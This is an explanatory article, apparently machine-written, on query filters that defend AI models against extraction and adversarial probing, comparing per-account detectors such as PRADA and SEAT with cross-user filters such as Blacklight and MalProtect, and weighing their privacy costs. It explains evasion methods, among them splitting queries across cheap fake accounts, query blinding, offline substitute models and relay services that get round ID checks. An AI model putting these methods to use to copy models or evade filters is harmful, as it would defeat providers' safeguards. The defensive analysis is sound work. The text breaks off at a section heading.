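# Query filters that pool information across users: defending AI models against extraction and adversarial probing, and the cost in privacy

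## What query filters defend against, and why attackers use many accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models usually keep the models on their own servers. A customer sends a query, such as a photograph to label or a question to answer, and gets back an output. A query filter inspects these queries and refuses, alters or flags some of them. Providers run these filters because some customers are trying to copy the model, and others are looking for inputs that fool it.

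Suppose a customer of an image-labelling service uploads a photograph of a house, and a different customer later uploads the same photograph. The service refuses the second request because its filter records every customer's queries and treats near-duplicates as a sign of attack. The second customer, who may well be an innocent estate agent, gets no label and can infer that someone else has already submitted the photograph. The provider could prevent this leak by comparing each customer's queries only with that customer's own earlier ones, but an attacker could then evade the filter by splitting the queries across many accounts.

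### Attacks that need only the model's answers

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, without seeing its internal parameters. Commercial image-labelling services give their customers this access. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, add the example of a spam filter. People outside the email company can't inspect the classifier, but they can send a message to their own inbox and see which folder it lands in.

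A spammer can exploit this by rewording a message until a version gets through. This is adversarial probing, which means sending many related queries to find an input that the model gets wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Most of the research uses pictures, for which the definition is exact. If *f*(*x*) is the label that the model gives to a picture *x*, then *x′* is an adversarial example when *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and the distance between *x* and *x′* is below some small limit. For example, the model might label a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a truck, even though a person would still see a dog.

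An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which change to the pixels shifts the label most, but one with only black-box access has to find it by trial. The well-known NES attack starts from a picture that already has the attacker's chosen wrong label and moves it in small steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise, keeping the wrong label throughout. To choose the direction of each step, the attacker adds four random patterns of noise to the current picture and sends 50 slightly varied copies of each, which takes 200 queries. Chen and colleagues ran this attack on small colour images and needed 325,200 queries on average for one adversarial example. A different method, which follows the border between two labels, needed 14,720. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) put the general range at a thousand to a million queries.

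Probing takes fewer queries now than it did then. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 14% of small images within 500 queries and on 81% within 5,000, under a tighter limit on the size of the change than Chen and colleagues had allowed. On the larger photographs in the ImageNet collection, it succeeded on 17% and 40%. A filter therefore still has hundreds or thousands of queries in which to detect an attack, and many of them are nearly identical because the attacker is making tiny changes to one picture. An attacker can get around the filter, however, by training a substitute model and finding adversarial examples for it that may also fool the target. No query filter can detect this trial and error, because it happens on the attacker's own computer.

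Model extraction is training a copy of a model on its answers to queries. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, describe a company that charges for each image label, and a customer who buys some labels, trains a model on them and stops paying. If the hidden model is a straight line, *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, two answers are enough to recover it, because *f*(0) is *b* and *f*(1) minus *f*(0) is *a*. Somebody who measured the same relationship in the real world would get noisy data and need many more points. Wang and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage by dividing the cost of rebuilding the model from freshly collected data by the cost of rebuilding it from the provider's answers, so a ratio above 1 means that extraction is cheaper.

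An attacker can copy a small model with very few queries. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result in which 100 queries, costing less than a dollar, were enough to copy a classifier of handwritten digits. A filter that acts only after thousands of suspicious queries would not stop such an attack. It is harder to say how many queries it takes to make a good copy of a large language model. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a larger one's answers to up to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries. With two of the four methods they compared, the copy became less accurate as the number of queries rose.

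Companies that want a model's broad abilities collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. AI labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, and the practice becomes model extraction when someone does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges across three such campaigns. The queries in a campaign need not closely resemble one another, since the attacker wants answers across a whole subject. A search for near-duplicates, which suits adversarial probing, may therefore miss the campaign.

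### The price of 200 accounts

A filter can judge each query by itself or keep a memory of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues argued for memory, because attempts to recognise a single adversarial input had a poor record and one query out of 14,720 looks harmless. The memory is a query store, a record of past queries or of data computed from them. A per-account detector compares a query only with earlier queries from the same account, while a cross-user filter's decisions about one user's query depend on the queries of other users.

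Defenses that monitor each account separately are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses many accounts that appear to belong to different people. *ADAGE* (2025), a paper on defending one type of neural network against extraction, acknowledges that an attacker could avoid its per-user analysis this way.

Banning accounts gives little protection against an attacker who can open many of them. If an attack needs 10,000 queries and the provider bans an account after 50 suspicious ones, each account yields 50 answers, so the attacker needs 10,000 / 50 = 200 accounts. In general, an attack of *Q* queries against a limit of *b* per account needs *Q* / *b* accounts, and if each account costs *c*, the defence adds (*Q* / *b*) × *c* to the attacker's expenses. Chen and colleagues accepted this logic and measured their own defence by the number of accounts an attacker would have to create.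 The calculation assumes that colluding accounts, meaning accounts run by one actor that share the work of a single attack, can continue where a banned one stopped. Li and colleagues point out that they can, because the attacker keeps every answer already received.

Many online services ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and fake confirmations are sold openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices of $0.26 per confirmation in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 200 confirmations would cost $52, $20 or $986. The averages span many online platforms, with no separate figure for AI providers, and cover only the phone check, not any other costs of opening an account.

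AI providers can also require proof of identity. In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). In response, Qian reports, agents travel to lower-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check. In an earlier black market of this kind, sellers asked less than $30 for an iris scan. If a verified AI account cost the same, 200 accounts would cost less than $6,000. That might deter someone who wants to fool one image classifier, but it is small compared with the cost of training a large language model.

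The provider can also ban accounts sooner. A limit of 5 suspicious queries instead of 50 would force the attacker to use 2,000 accounts instead of 200, but many more honest customers will send 5 suspicious-looking queries than will send 50. To make using many accounts harder, *ADAGE* mentions requiring each user to solve a computational puzzle, or having a trusted third party confirm that each account belongs to a different person. An attacker who knows the limit is 50 can stop at 49 queries per account. This takes 205 accounts instead of 200, but none are banned, so the attacker can reuse them all in the next attack. Real campaigns do use many accounts. The exchanges that Anthropic counted came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

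A cross-user filter puts all 10,000 queries into one store. Once 50 similar queries have accumulated, the filter can refuse the next one, whichever account sends it. Buying more accounts no longer helps, so the attacker has to make the queries look unrelated, which is harder than registering phone numbers for new accounts.

### Error rates and side channels

Any such filter makes mistakes. Its true positive rate is the share of attack queries it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent queries it flags. Because attacks are rare, a filter with a low false positive rate can still wrongly flag many people. If a service receives 1,000 attack queries and a million innocent ones in a day, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 900 attack queries and 1,000 innocent ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

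The same two rates measure how much information a filter leaks. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) studies side channels, which are ways to learn private information from the behaviour of a component around the model rather than from the model itself. A trained model on its own answers each query independently, so one customer's answers reveal nothing about another customer's queries. With a cross-user filter, the response to a query also depends on everything in the store.

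The attack that follows is query membership inference. Debenedetti and colleagues set it up as a guessing game in which a snooper has a query *x* and must say whether someone else sent it to the service earlier. The true positive rate is the share of previously sent queries that the snooper correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of unsent queries that the snooper wrongly calls sent. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Against one cross-user filter, Debenedetti and colleagues achieved a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% by sending *x* and watching for a refusal.

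The snooper must already have the query, or something very close to it, and learns that somebody sent it but not who. This reveals little if the query is a holiday photograph, but more if it is a confidential document that only a few people have, because knowing that someone uploaded it narrows down the suspects.

### Three separate costs in privacy

One drawback of pooling queries, though not the only one, is that users may be able to infer things about each other. This can happen only if the filter's decisions depend on other people's queries and the snooper can see those decisions. A provider that uses pooled queries only to choose which accounts its staff should investigate therefore reveals far less to an outsider than one that refuses queries on the spot.

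The data that the provider must store and read raises a separate privacy concern. Even a per-account detector needs a query store, and Chen and colleagues warned that keeping queries for longer than necessary carries privacy risks. The store can be modest. Li and colleagues assume that the provider empties it every day or two, and it can hold fingerprints, which are short codes computed so that similar queries match, instead of the pictures themselves. Finding a campaign that hides among ordinary accounts takes much more data. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) considers a provider that has failed to link the accounts through network, payment and device records, and assumes that it holds a numerical summary of every query's content along with weeks of past traffic. Exposure to the provider and leaks to other customers can each occur without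 the other. A table of fingerprints may contain nothing an employee could read and still leak information to other customers through refusals. If the provider instead reviews full conversations confidentially, it sees everything, but other customers learn nothing.

Innocent users whom a filter flags by mistake may lose an answer or an account, or have a stranger read what they wrote. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a CCTV camera, which are nearly identical for ordinary reasons. Khilar lists groups that look coordinated because in a sense they are, such as hundreds of students with the same homework deadline, or a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks just like someone distilling it. A cross-user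 filter can penalise people because their queries resemble those of someone they have never met, whereas a per-account detector judges them only on their own.

Relays make it harder to define which users are innocent. A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to another company's model through accounts the relay controls. Qian found students, professors, hobbyists and software developers among the customers of Chinese relays, and most of them wanted cheap access to a model they could not otherwise buy. They are getting around the provider's restrictions, but most are not copying anything. When the provider investigates a relay's accounts, it can see all of these customers' requests. When it bans the accounts, it cuts all of the customers off, at least for the few hours that Qian says it takes to set up a replacement.

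## Detectors that watch one account at a time

The early detectors kept a separate query store for each account. Chen and colleagues designed one in 2019 to catch adversarial probing of image classifiers. Two others from the same period, PRADA and SEAT, were designed to detect model extraction. Later filters use the same basic parts and differ mostly in whose queries go into the store.

### From a picture to a ban

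A detector of this kind has to decide whether two pictures are nearly the same, and comparing pixels is a poor way to do it. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images, each made of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to every number makes a picture slightly brighter but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77 in straight-line distance. The pictures that the unmodified NES attack sends around a single point are only about 0.03 apart, so an attacker could push the queries much further apart by varying their brightness.

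To prevent this, the detector passes each picture through a similarity encoder, a small neural network that turns the picture into 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike to a person should get similar numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures, some consisting of a picture and an altered copy (rotated, shifted, cropped or brightened, for example) and others of two different pictures. Training minimised

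*L* = ‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the encodings of a picture and its altered copy, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ are those of two different pictures. The encoder lowers *L* by moving copies together and different pictures apart. Two different pictures with a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 6, while a pair at 12 adds nothing.

For each account, the provider stores an encoding of about 512 bytes for every recent query and doesn't need to keep the pictures. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the *k* stored queries nearest to it and averages their distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack. The provider then either closes the account at once or waits for a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban.

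Chen and colleagues chose *k* = 50. A larger *k* permits a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart. But it also gives each account more queries before the detector can act. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. That is one false alarm per 1,000 queries, and since a single alarm closes the account, a busy honest customer might soon lose theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

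### A small example

Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 1, and each encoding has two numbers instead of 256. An account has already sent five pictures, and its sixth has the encoding (0, 0).

| Earlier query | Encoding | Distance from the new query |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, version 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| Dog, version 2 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Dog, version 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| House | (6, 8) | 10 |
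| Bicycle | (5, 12) | 13 |

The three nearest pictures are the dogs, and their average distance is (0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.8. This is below 1, so the detector flags the query. If the account had never sent version 3, the house would be the third nearest picture and the average would be (0.5 + 0.9 + 10) / 3 = 3.8, so the query would pass. The detector therefore doesn't flag a customer who uploads the same photograph two or three times by mistake.

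Suppose the attacker had sent version 1, the house and the bicycle from one account, and the other two dogs from another. If the new query comes from the first account, its average distance is (0.5 + 10 + 13) / 3 = 7.8, which looks innocent. If it comes from the second, the detector can't run the test, because that account has only two stored queries.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) notes that this waiting period limits how often the detector can raise an alarm. Each detection clears the store, and the detector then needs *k* new queries before it can test another. An attack of *Q* queries can therefore trigger at most *Q* / (*k* + 1) detections, or one per 51 queries when *k* = 50.

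### How many accounts the attacks needed

When attackers made no effort to hide, Chen and colleagues' detector raised an alarm almost as often as this limit allows. The NES attack triggered 6,377 detections over 325,200 queries, and the attack that follows the border between two labels triggered 288 over 14,720. One alarm per 51 queries would give about 6,376 and 288. Both attacks still succeeded every time if the attacker opened a new account after each ban. Li and colleagues, who built the cross-user filter Blacklight, later complained that the detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, which is the rate that one alarm per 51 queries produces.

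Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector with what they called query blinding. They altered each picture before sending it, hoping that the model would give the same label but the detector would treat the query as unrelated to the others. When they changed the brightness, NES succeeded in 55% of attempts and still triggered 264 detections. The most effective method used a second neural network, trained to change each picture a great deal while keeping its label. NES then succeeded in 76% of attempts with 97 detections, so each account lasted about 138 queries instead of 51. The same attack triggered only 12 detections when Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder with plain pixel distance, which means that an attacker needed about eight times as many accounts against the encoder.

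An attacker can also reduce the number of accounts needed by doing more of the work offline. Zheng and colleagues used the same detector against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's model do a different job. They made a classifier built for everyday objects sort photographs of skin lesions by surrounding each photograph with a specially designed frame. Designing the frame entirely through queries to the target took 51,480 queries and triggered 980 detections. Designing it first on their own model and using the target only for fine-tuning took 4,680 queries and triggered 78 detections, while accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.7%.

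### PRADA and SEAT

Because extraction queries can be so varied, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks at the overall pattern of distances between an account's queries. For each new picture, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture from the same account that received the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use, as distances between random points in a bounded space do. The extraction attacks of the time started with a few real pictures and made new ones by shifting each by a fixed step, which produced many distances of nearly the same size.

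PRADA measures the difference with the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for whether data fit a bell curve. The test gives a number *W* between 0 and 1, where lower values mean a worse fit, and PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a chosen threshold. It waits until it has more than 100 distances and ignores any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA caught one attack after 120 queries, 20 after the attacker had switched from real pictures to synthetic ones. The slowest detection took 5,560 queries, and there were no false alarms. PRADA did worse on traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one attack, because that attack used large steps and its distances happened to resemble those of ordinary queries. With a threshold of 0.94, it caught this attack after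 440 queries but raised many false alarms on photographs that a car might take while approaching a road sign. The car sends a run of similar pictures of one sign, then starts on another, so the distances don't form a bell curve.

PRADA is also weak against attackers who use real photographs from other collections instead of making synthetic ones. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four image classifiers, judging each account on batches of 500 queries. PRADA detected 97% to 100% of the batches from attacks that alter earlier pictures step by step, but at most 28% of those from Knockoff, which uses real photographs. On traffic signs, it detected none of the Knockoff batches. *D-ADD* (2025) reports the same weakness.

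SEAT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, applied the similarity encoder to extraction. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), its encoder is trained adversarially, meaning on pictures altered to fool it, and relies on extraction queries often resembling one another in ways that ordinary queries don't. SEAT reportedly counts the pairs of similar queries within an account and treats too many as a sign of extraction. This is well suited to catching an attack that makes each new picture by slightly altering an old one, because every alteration creates another similar pair.

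SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). This is the best-known figure for SEAT, but it is a maximum, so some attacks presumably needed fewer accounts. Yao and colleagues' tests suggest that SEAT was less one-sided than PRADA. Given 500 queries, their version of SEAT caught 69% to 91% of the batches from a step-by-step attack and 0% to 65% of those from Knockoff, depending on the classifier. Given only 50 queries, it caught no more than about 10% from either attack.

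### Why splitting the queries works so well

All three detectors compare queries in pairs, and an attacker who splits the queries across accounts removes most of the pairs. A store of *n* queries contains *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs. One of the attacks on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries, which make 1,279,200 pairs on one account. If the attacker divides them evenly among 16 accounts, each store has 4,950 pairs, and the 16 stores together have 79,200, or 94% fewer than the single account.

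The attacker can also divide the queries so that no account sends two versions of the same picture. The 1,600-query attack begins with 100 real digits and doubles its collection four times by making an altered copy of every picture, so it ends with 16 versions of each digit. Each of the 16 accounts can then send one version of every digit. That is only 100 queries per account, too few for PRADA to run its test. Juuti and colleagues admitted the general problem: "Using a sufficient number of clients, PRADA can be circumvented." They found that evading PRADA from one account, by padding the attack with harmless-looking queries, would have taken 14,274 extra queries.

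The design protects users from one another, since a snooper with a separate account gets the same response whether or not anyone else has sent the picture. This protection doesn't extend to people who share an account. If a relay sends many customers' requests through one account, a customer's picture could trigger a ban because another customer had sent similar ones.

With PRADA, the provider stores the pictures themselves, which Juuti and colleagues estimated at 1 to 30 megabytes per account, while Chen and colleagues' detector stores only the encodings.

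### What the accounts would cost

Chen and colleagues expected the cost of opening accounts to deter attackers. They also considered an attacker who uses a single account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger a ban. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, this attacker can wait for the store to empty before continuing. One adversarial example would require 97 such waits, or 9,700 hours, which is more than a year. If the provider instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can replace them with 10,000 irrelevant ones each time. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the cheapest attack on an undefended model.

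An attacker with 97 accounts avoids both the wait and the extra queries. They would cost about $25 at the University of Cambridge's US average of $0.26 per fake phone confirmation. The table shows the costs of this and the other attacks at that price, at the Japanese average of $4.93, and at the black-market price of $30 per iris scan.

| Attack | Accounts | At $0.26 | At $4.93 | At $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
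| NES, no disguise | 6,377 | $1,658 | $31,439 | $191,310 |
| Border-following, no disguise | 288 | $75 | $1,420 | $8,640 |
| NES with redrawn pictures | 97 | $25 | $478 | $2,910 |
| Extraction against SEAT, highest reported figure | 65 | $17 | $320 | $1,950 |
| Extraction of the digit classifier, split to avoid PRADA | 16 | $4 | $79 | $480 |

Only the undisguised NES attack is expensive at US phone prices, and no attacker who knew about the detector would choose it. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the Cambridge research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs of fake confirmations were "absolutely trivial".

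The cost argument is stronger against adversarial probing than against extraction. An attacker who wants 1,000 adversarial examples must repeat the attack 1,000 times. At 97 accounts per attack, the phone confirmations would cost about $25,000. Extracting the model requires paying only once, and the attacker can then use the copy to look for adversarial examples offline.

A provider could make accounts more expensive by requiring a deposit. A $100 deposit would bring the cost of 97 accounts to $9,700, but every honest customer would have to pay it too, and an attacker who avoided detection might get the money back.

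Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINet, can act sooner because it compares each query with examples from the model's training data instead of waiting for an account to build up a history. On batches of 50 queries, it caught between 80% and 100% of attackers' batches and wrongly flagged up to 4.1% of innocent ones. But even if it banned every malicious account after 50 queries, an attacker who wanted to send 50,000 would need 1,000 accounts, which would cost $260 in US phone confirmations. Yao and colleagues therefore also compared accounts with one another. In a simulation with 100 accounts, they identified colluding accounts with more than 91% accuracy, but they used 50,000 queries from each account, far more than an attacker with many accounts would need to send from any one.

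These detectors are now mainly of historical interest. Their designers tested them on image classifiers, mostly against a single attacker sending thousands of queries in a row. A modern distillation campaign can split its queries among accounts so that each sends no more than an ordinary customer. In 2026, Khilar tested per-account monitors on such campaigns, and the monitors caught essentially none.

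## Blacklight: one table of query fingerprints for all users

To catch attackers who split their queries across accounts, a provider could try running an existing detector as if all customers shared one account. Li and colleagues tried this with the nearest-neighbour detector and PRADA, and both became too slow. With a million small images stored, the nearest-neighbour detector took 12 seconds to check each new query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the image classifier answered in 50 milliseconds. PRADA also became much less accurate, because one more query barely changes the pattern of distances among a million.

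Blacklight, whose final version Li and colleagues presented in 2022, compares fingerprints of queries instead of measuring distances. It reduces each query to a fingerprint of 50 codes and stores all users' fingerprints in one table. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with any earlier one, the service refuses the query, whichever account sent it.

### From a picture to 50 codes

Blacklight first rounds the pixels. It divides each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 255, by 50 and drops the remainder, so 60 and 85 both become 1. This removes most of the tiny changes an attacker makes. Only the filter uses the rounded picture. If the query passes, the model receives the original.

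Before rounding, Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel. For a pixel with value *x* and salt *s*, the rounded value is

*Q*(*x*) = ⌊((*x* + *s*) mod 255) / 50⌋,

where "mod 255" means that values above 255 wrap round to the bottom of the scale and the brackets mean rounding down. The salt hides the points at which one rounded value changes to the next. When Li and colleagues left it out, attackers who had worked out the filter's settings succeeded in up to 25% of attempts. With the salt, they never succeeded.

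Blacklight then lays the rows of the picture end to end. A CIFAR-10 image becomes a line of 3,072 numbers. A window 20 numbers wide slides along it one place at a time, giving 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows. For ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits, the window is 50 numbers wide. The digits have large black backgrounds, so short windows from two unrelated digits would often be identical.

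A hash function turns each window into a number that looks random. Identical windows always produce the same hash, but changing a single value in a window produces an unrelated one, and recovering the pixels from the hash is impractical. Blacklight uses the standard hash function SHA-3, with a second secret salt mixed in.

Of the 3,053 hashes, Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the fingerprint. Because hashes look random, this is like choosing 50 windows at random, except that identical pictures always give the same 50. Blacklight then looks up each of a new query's 50 hashes in the table and counts how many each earlier query shares.

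### A row of eight pixels

In a small example, a picture has eight pixels, each window covers three of them, and a fingerprint has three hashes. The filter refuses a query that shares more than one hash with an earlier query. The salts are zero for now.

| Query | Pixels | After rounding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 30, 64, 110, 160, 171, 220, 97 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 92, 87, 78 |
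| Near-copy | 14, 27, 66, 108, 162, 169, 218, 101 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 2 | 92, 87, 63 |
| Unrelated | 200, 180, 90, 40, 20, 130, 140, 210 | 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 | 96, 88, 71 |

The original has six windows: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 3), (3, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 1). Suppose their hashes are 41, 87, 15, 92, 63 and 78. The filter keeps the three largest, 92, 87 and 78, as the fingerprint. In the near-copy, every pixel has changed, but only the last one has a new rounded value, so the first five windows are the same. The sixth window's hash is now 29 instead of 78, so 63 replaces 78 in the fingerprint. The two fingerprints still share 92 and 87, so the filter refuses the near-copy. The unrelated picture shares no hashes with either fingerprint, so the model answers that query.

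A salt of 10 on the last pixel would have turned 97 into 107 and 101 into 111. Both round to 2, so the two fingerprints would have been identical. With other salts, a different pixel might have crossed a rounding boundary instead.

Li and colleagues also worked out how likely a match is for real fingerprints. If two pictures have *N* windows each and differ in *D* of them, the probability that they share more than *T* of the *S* hashes in their fingerprints is at most

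Σ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) × C(*D*, *S* − *k*) / C(*N*, *S*), added up over every *k* from *T* + 1 to *S*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the chance of drawing more than *T* white balls in *S* draws from an urn that contains *N* balls, *N* − *D* of them white. For CIFAR-10 images, *N* is 3,053, *S* is 50 and *T* is 25. Two pictures that differ in 600 windows will share nearly 40 hashes on average, so a match is almost certain. If they differ in 2,500 windows, the probability is below one in a million.

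### What stays in the table

How much the table could reveal depends partly on how long the provider keeps it. Li and colleagues assume a day or two but leave the exact interval to the provider.

Clearing the table more often would protect privacy but help an attacker who waits for the next clearing after each refusal. The fastest such attack that Li and colleagues tested needed 1,092 clearings on average, which would take about three years with daily clearing but about 45 days with hourly clearing.

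The provider draws new salts each time it clears the table. Until then, it applies the same salts to every customer's queries, because otherwise copies sent from two accounts would not match. A thief who stole the table without the salts could not check whether a particular picture was in it. Someone with an account doesn't need the salts to check, because the service applies them to every query it receives.

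Blacklight stores each new query's fingerprint in the table before looking for matches, and Li and colleagues make no exception for queries that it then refuses. A customer who resends a refused picture will therefore be refused again, and anyone who tests the filter with a picture leaves its fingerprint in the table.

### How well it stopped attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs. They ran eight attacks against each, starting from 1,000 pictures (500 for ImageNet), and allowed up to 100,000 queries per attempt. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. When it refused the queries it had flagged, no attack succeeded. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

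| Attack | Success without a filter | Queries needed without a filter | Average queries to detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using the model's probabilities | 100% | 12,621 | 2 | 98.3% |
| NES, using only the label | 89% | 67,126 | 2 | 98.7% |
| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 2 | 99.4% |
| Boundary | 95% | 6,082 | 25 | 64.4% |
| HSJA | 100% | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% |
| QEBA | 99% | 1,009 | 6 | 96.9% |
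| Policy-Driven | 100% | 1,198 | 7 | 97.3% |
| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 8 | 96.8% |

Blacklight flagged fewer queries from the Boundary attack, which moves slowly toward the picture the attacker wants to disguise, but the attack still failed when Li and colleagues gave it a million queries. Stopping an attack is less impressive where it was failing anyway. On handwritten digits, the label-only version of NES succeeded in just 1% of attempts with no filter. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time without Blacklight, and Blacklight stopped them all.

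Li and colleagues chose to refuse queries instead of banning accounts because an innocent customer flagged by mistake then loses one answer, not the whole account. Refusal works only if the filter catches nearly every attack query. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this would take more computation and might accidentally reveal correct answers.

The same method works on short texts if the filter replaces each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In a test on film reviews, three attacks that reword a review to change its classification succeeded 86% to 100% of the time without the filter and never with it. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the attacks' queries and wrongly flagged 0.49% of innocent queries.

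A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million need about 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems handled 300 million images a day. At that rate, the table would grow by 480 gigabytes a day, which a large company could easily store. On a desktop computer, checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the time didn't grow with the table. Larger photographs took longer because they have more windows to hash, but a graphics card brought the time down to 20 milliseconds.

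Later attacks that adapt to the filter have defeated Blacklight and others like it.

### MalProtect: a shared history for malware

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) also pools queries across users to counter attackers with many accounts. It protects classifiers that decide whether a program is malware. These classifiers represent a program as a list of ones and zeros, which record whether it has each of many thousands of features, such as contacting a certain network address. An attacker can't change a feature slightly, as with a pixel, so the attacks that Rashid and Such tested copy features from harmless programs into the malware until the classifier accepts it, usually within 100 queries.

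MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and gives each newly submitted program six scores. One score takes the number of features that differ between the new program and its nearest neighbour in the history, and compares it with the average difference between programs in the training data. If the nearest neighbour differs in 6 features and the average is 60, the score is (60 − 6) / 60 = 0.9, which is suspiciously high. Another score rises when the new program shares unusually many features with an earlier one. This helps because an attacker can add harmless features to make the programs differ more, but has to keep the features that make the malware work. Two scores measure whether the program has an abnormal number of features. The last two use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on ordinary programs,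 so it reconstructs strange ones badly.

A small decision model combines the scores. If it detects an attack, the service returns "malware", and the attacker may not realise that a filter exists. But a developer whose harmless program sets off the filter gets a false verdict with no explanation.

When attackers knew the training data, their average success rate against the undefended classifiers peaked at 84% to 94%, depending on the collection of programs. MalProtect reduced this to between 5% and 13%. The older detectors that Rashid and Such adapted for comparison did much worse, letting through 62% to 71% of the attacks on one collection of Android programs.

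It is less clear how much of this success came from pooling. The score that most influenced MalProtect's decisions compares the autoencoder's error on the new program with its errors on the training data, so it doesn't use other users' queries. The scores based on similarity to earlier queries had less influence. A filter that judged each program alone might have caught many of the same attacks, but Rashid and Such didn't test a version without the shared history.

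MalProtect would also be hard to run on a busy service. Checking a query against 10,000 others took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. If a service receives a million queries a day, the last 10,000 cover only about 14 minutes. Rashid and Such put the storage for 10,000 queries at 0.08 megabytes. That is 8 bytes per query, hardly enough to record which of 10,000 or more features a program has.

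### When strangers send the same picture

Blacklight refuses a query if it matches even one earlier query. If 500 people upload the same popular picture in one day, the first gets an answer and the other 499 get refusals.

Li and colleagues estimated how often Blacklight flags innocent pictures. When they sent it a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the table, it flagged 0.37%. They then sent 80,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of 20 subjects, such as daisies and toasters. Blacklight again flagged 0.37% on average, ranging from 0.03% for flies to 1.01% for snails. On 553,910 stills from YouTube videos of celebrities, it flagged 1.74%. An ordinary hash used to find altered copies of a picture flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the stills.

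These figures leave out exact duplicates, which Li and colleagues removed before testing. A real service couldn't do that, and Blacklight would refuse every duplicate. The Flickr searches returned an average of 1,036 duplicates per subject. Adding them back raises the average share of refusals from 0.37% to about 1.7%, or 17,000 a day for a service that receives a million queries a day. For toasters, the share would be about 4.5%, and for the video stills about 7.3%. Duplicates might be rarer or much more common in a real service's traffic than in Flickr searches. A service that checks product photographs for online shops, for example, would receive the same manufacturer's picture many times.

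Stills from fixed cameras are even harder for Blacklight. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it on 100 sequences of 50 successive stills. It flagged all 100 with the settings for small images and 96 with those for large images. These counts are high partly because one flagged still was enough for a whole sequence to count as flagged. Even if Blacklight flagged only 1.74% of stills, independently of one another, it would flag at least one still in 58% of such sequences.

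### Why no threshold avoids both errors

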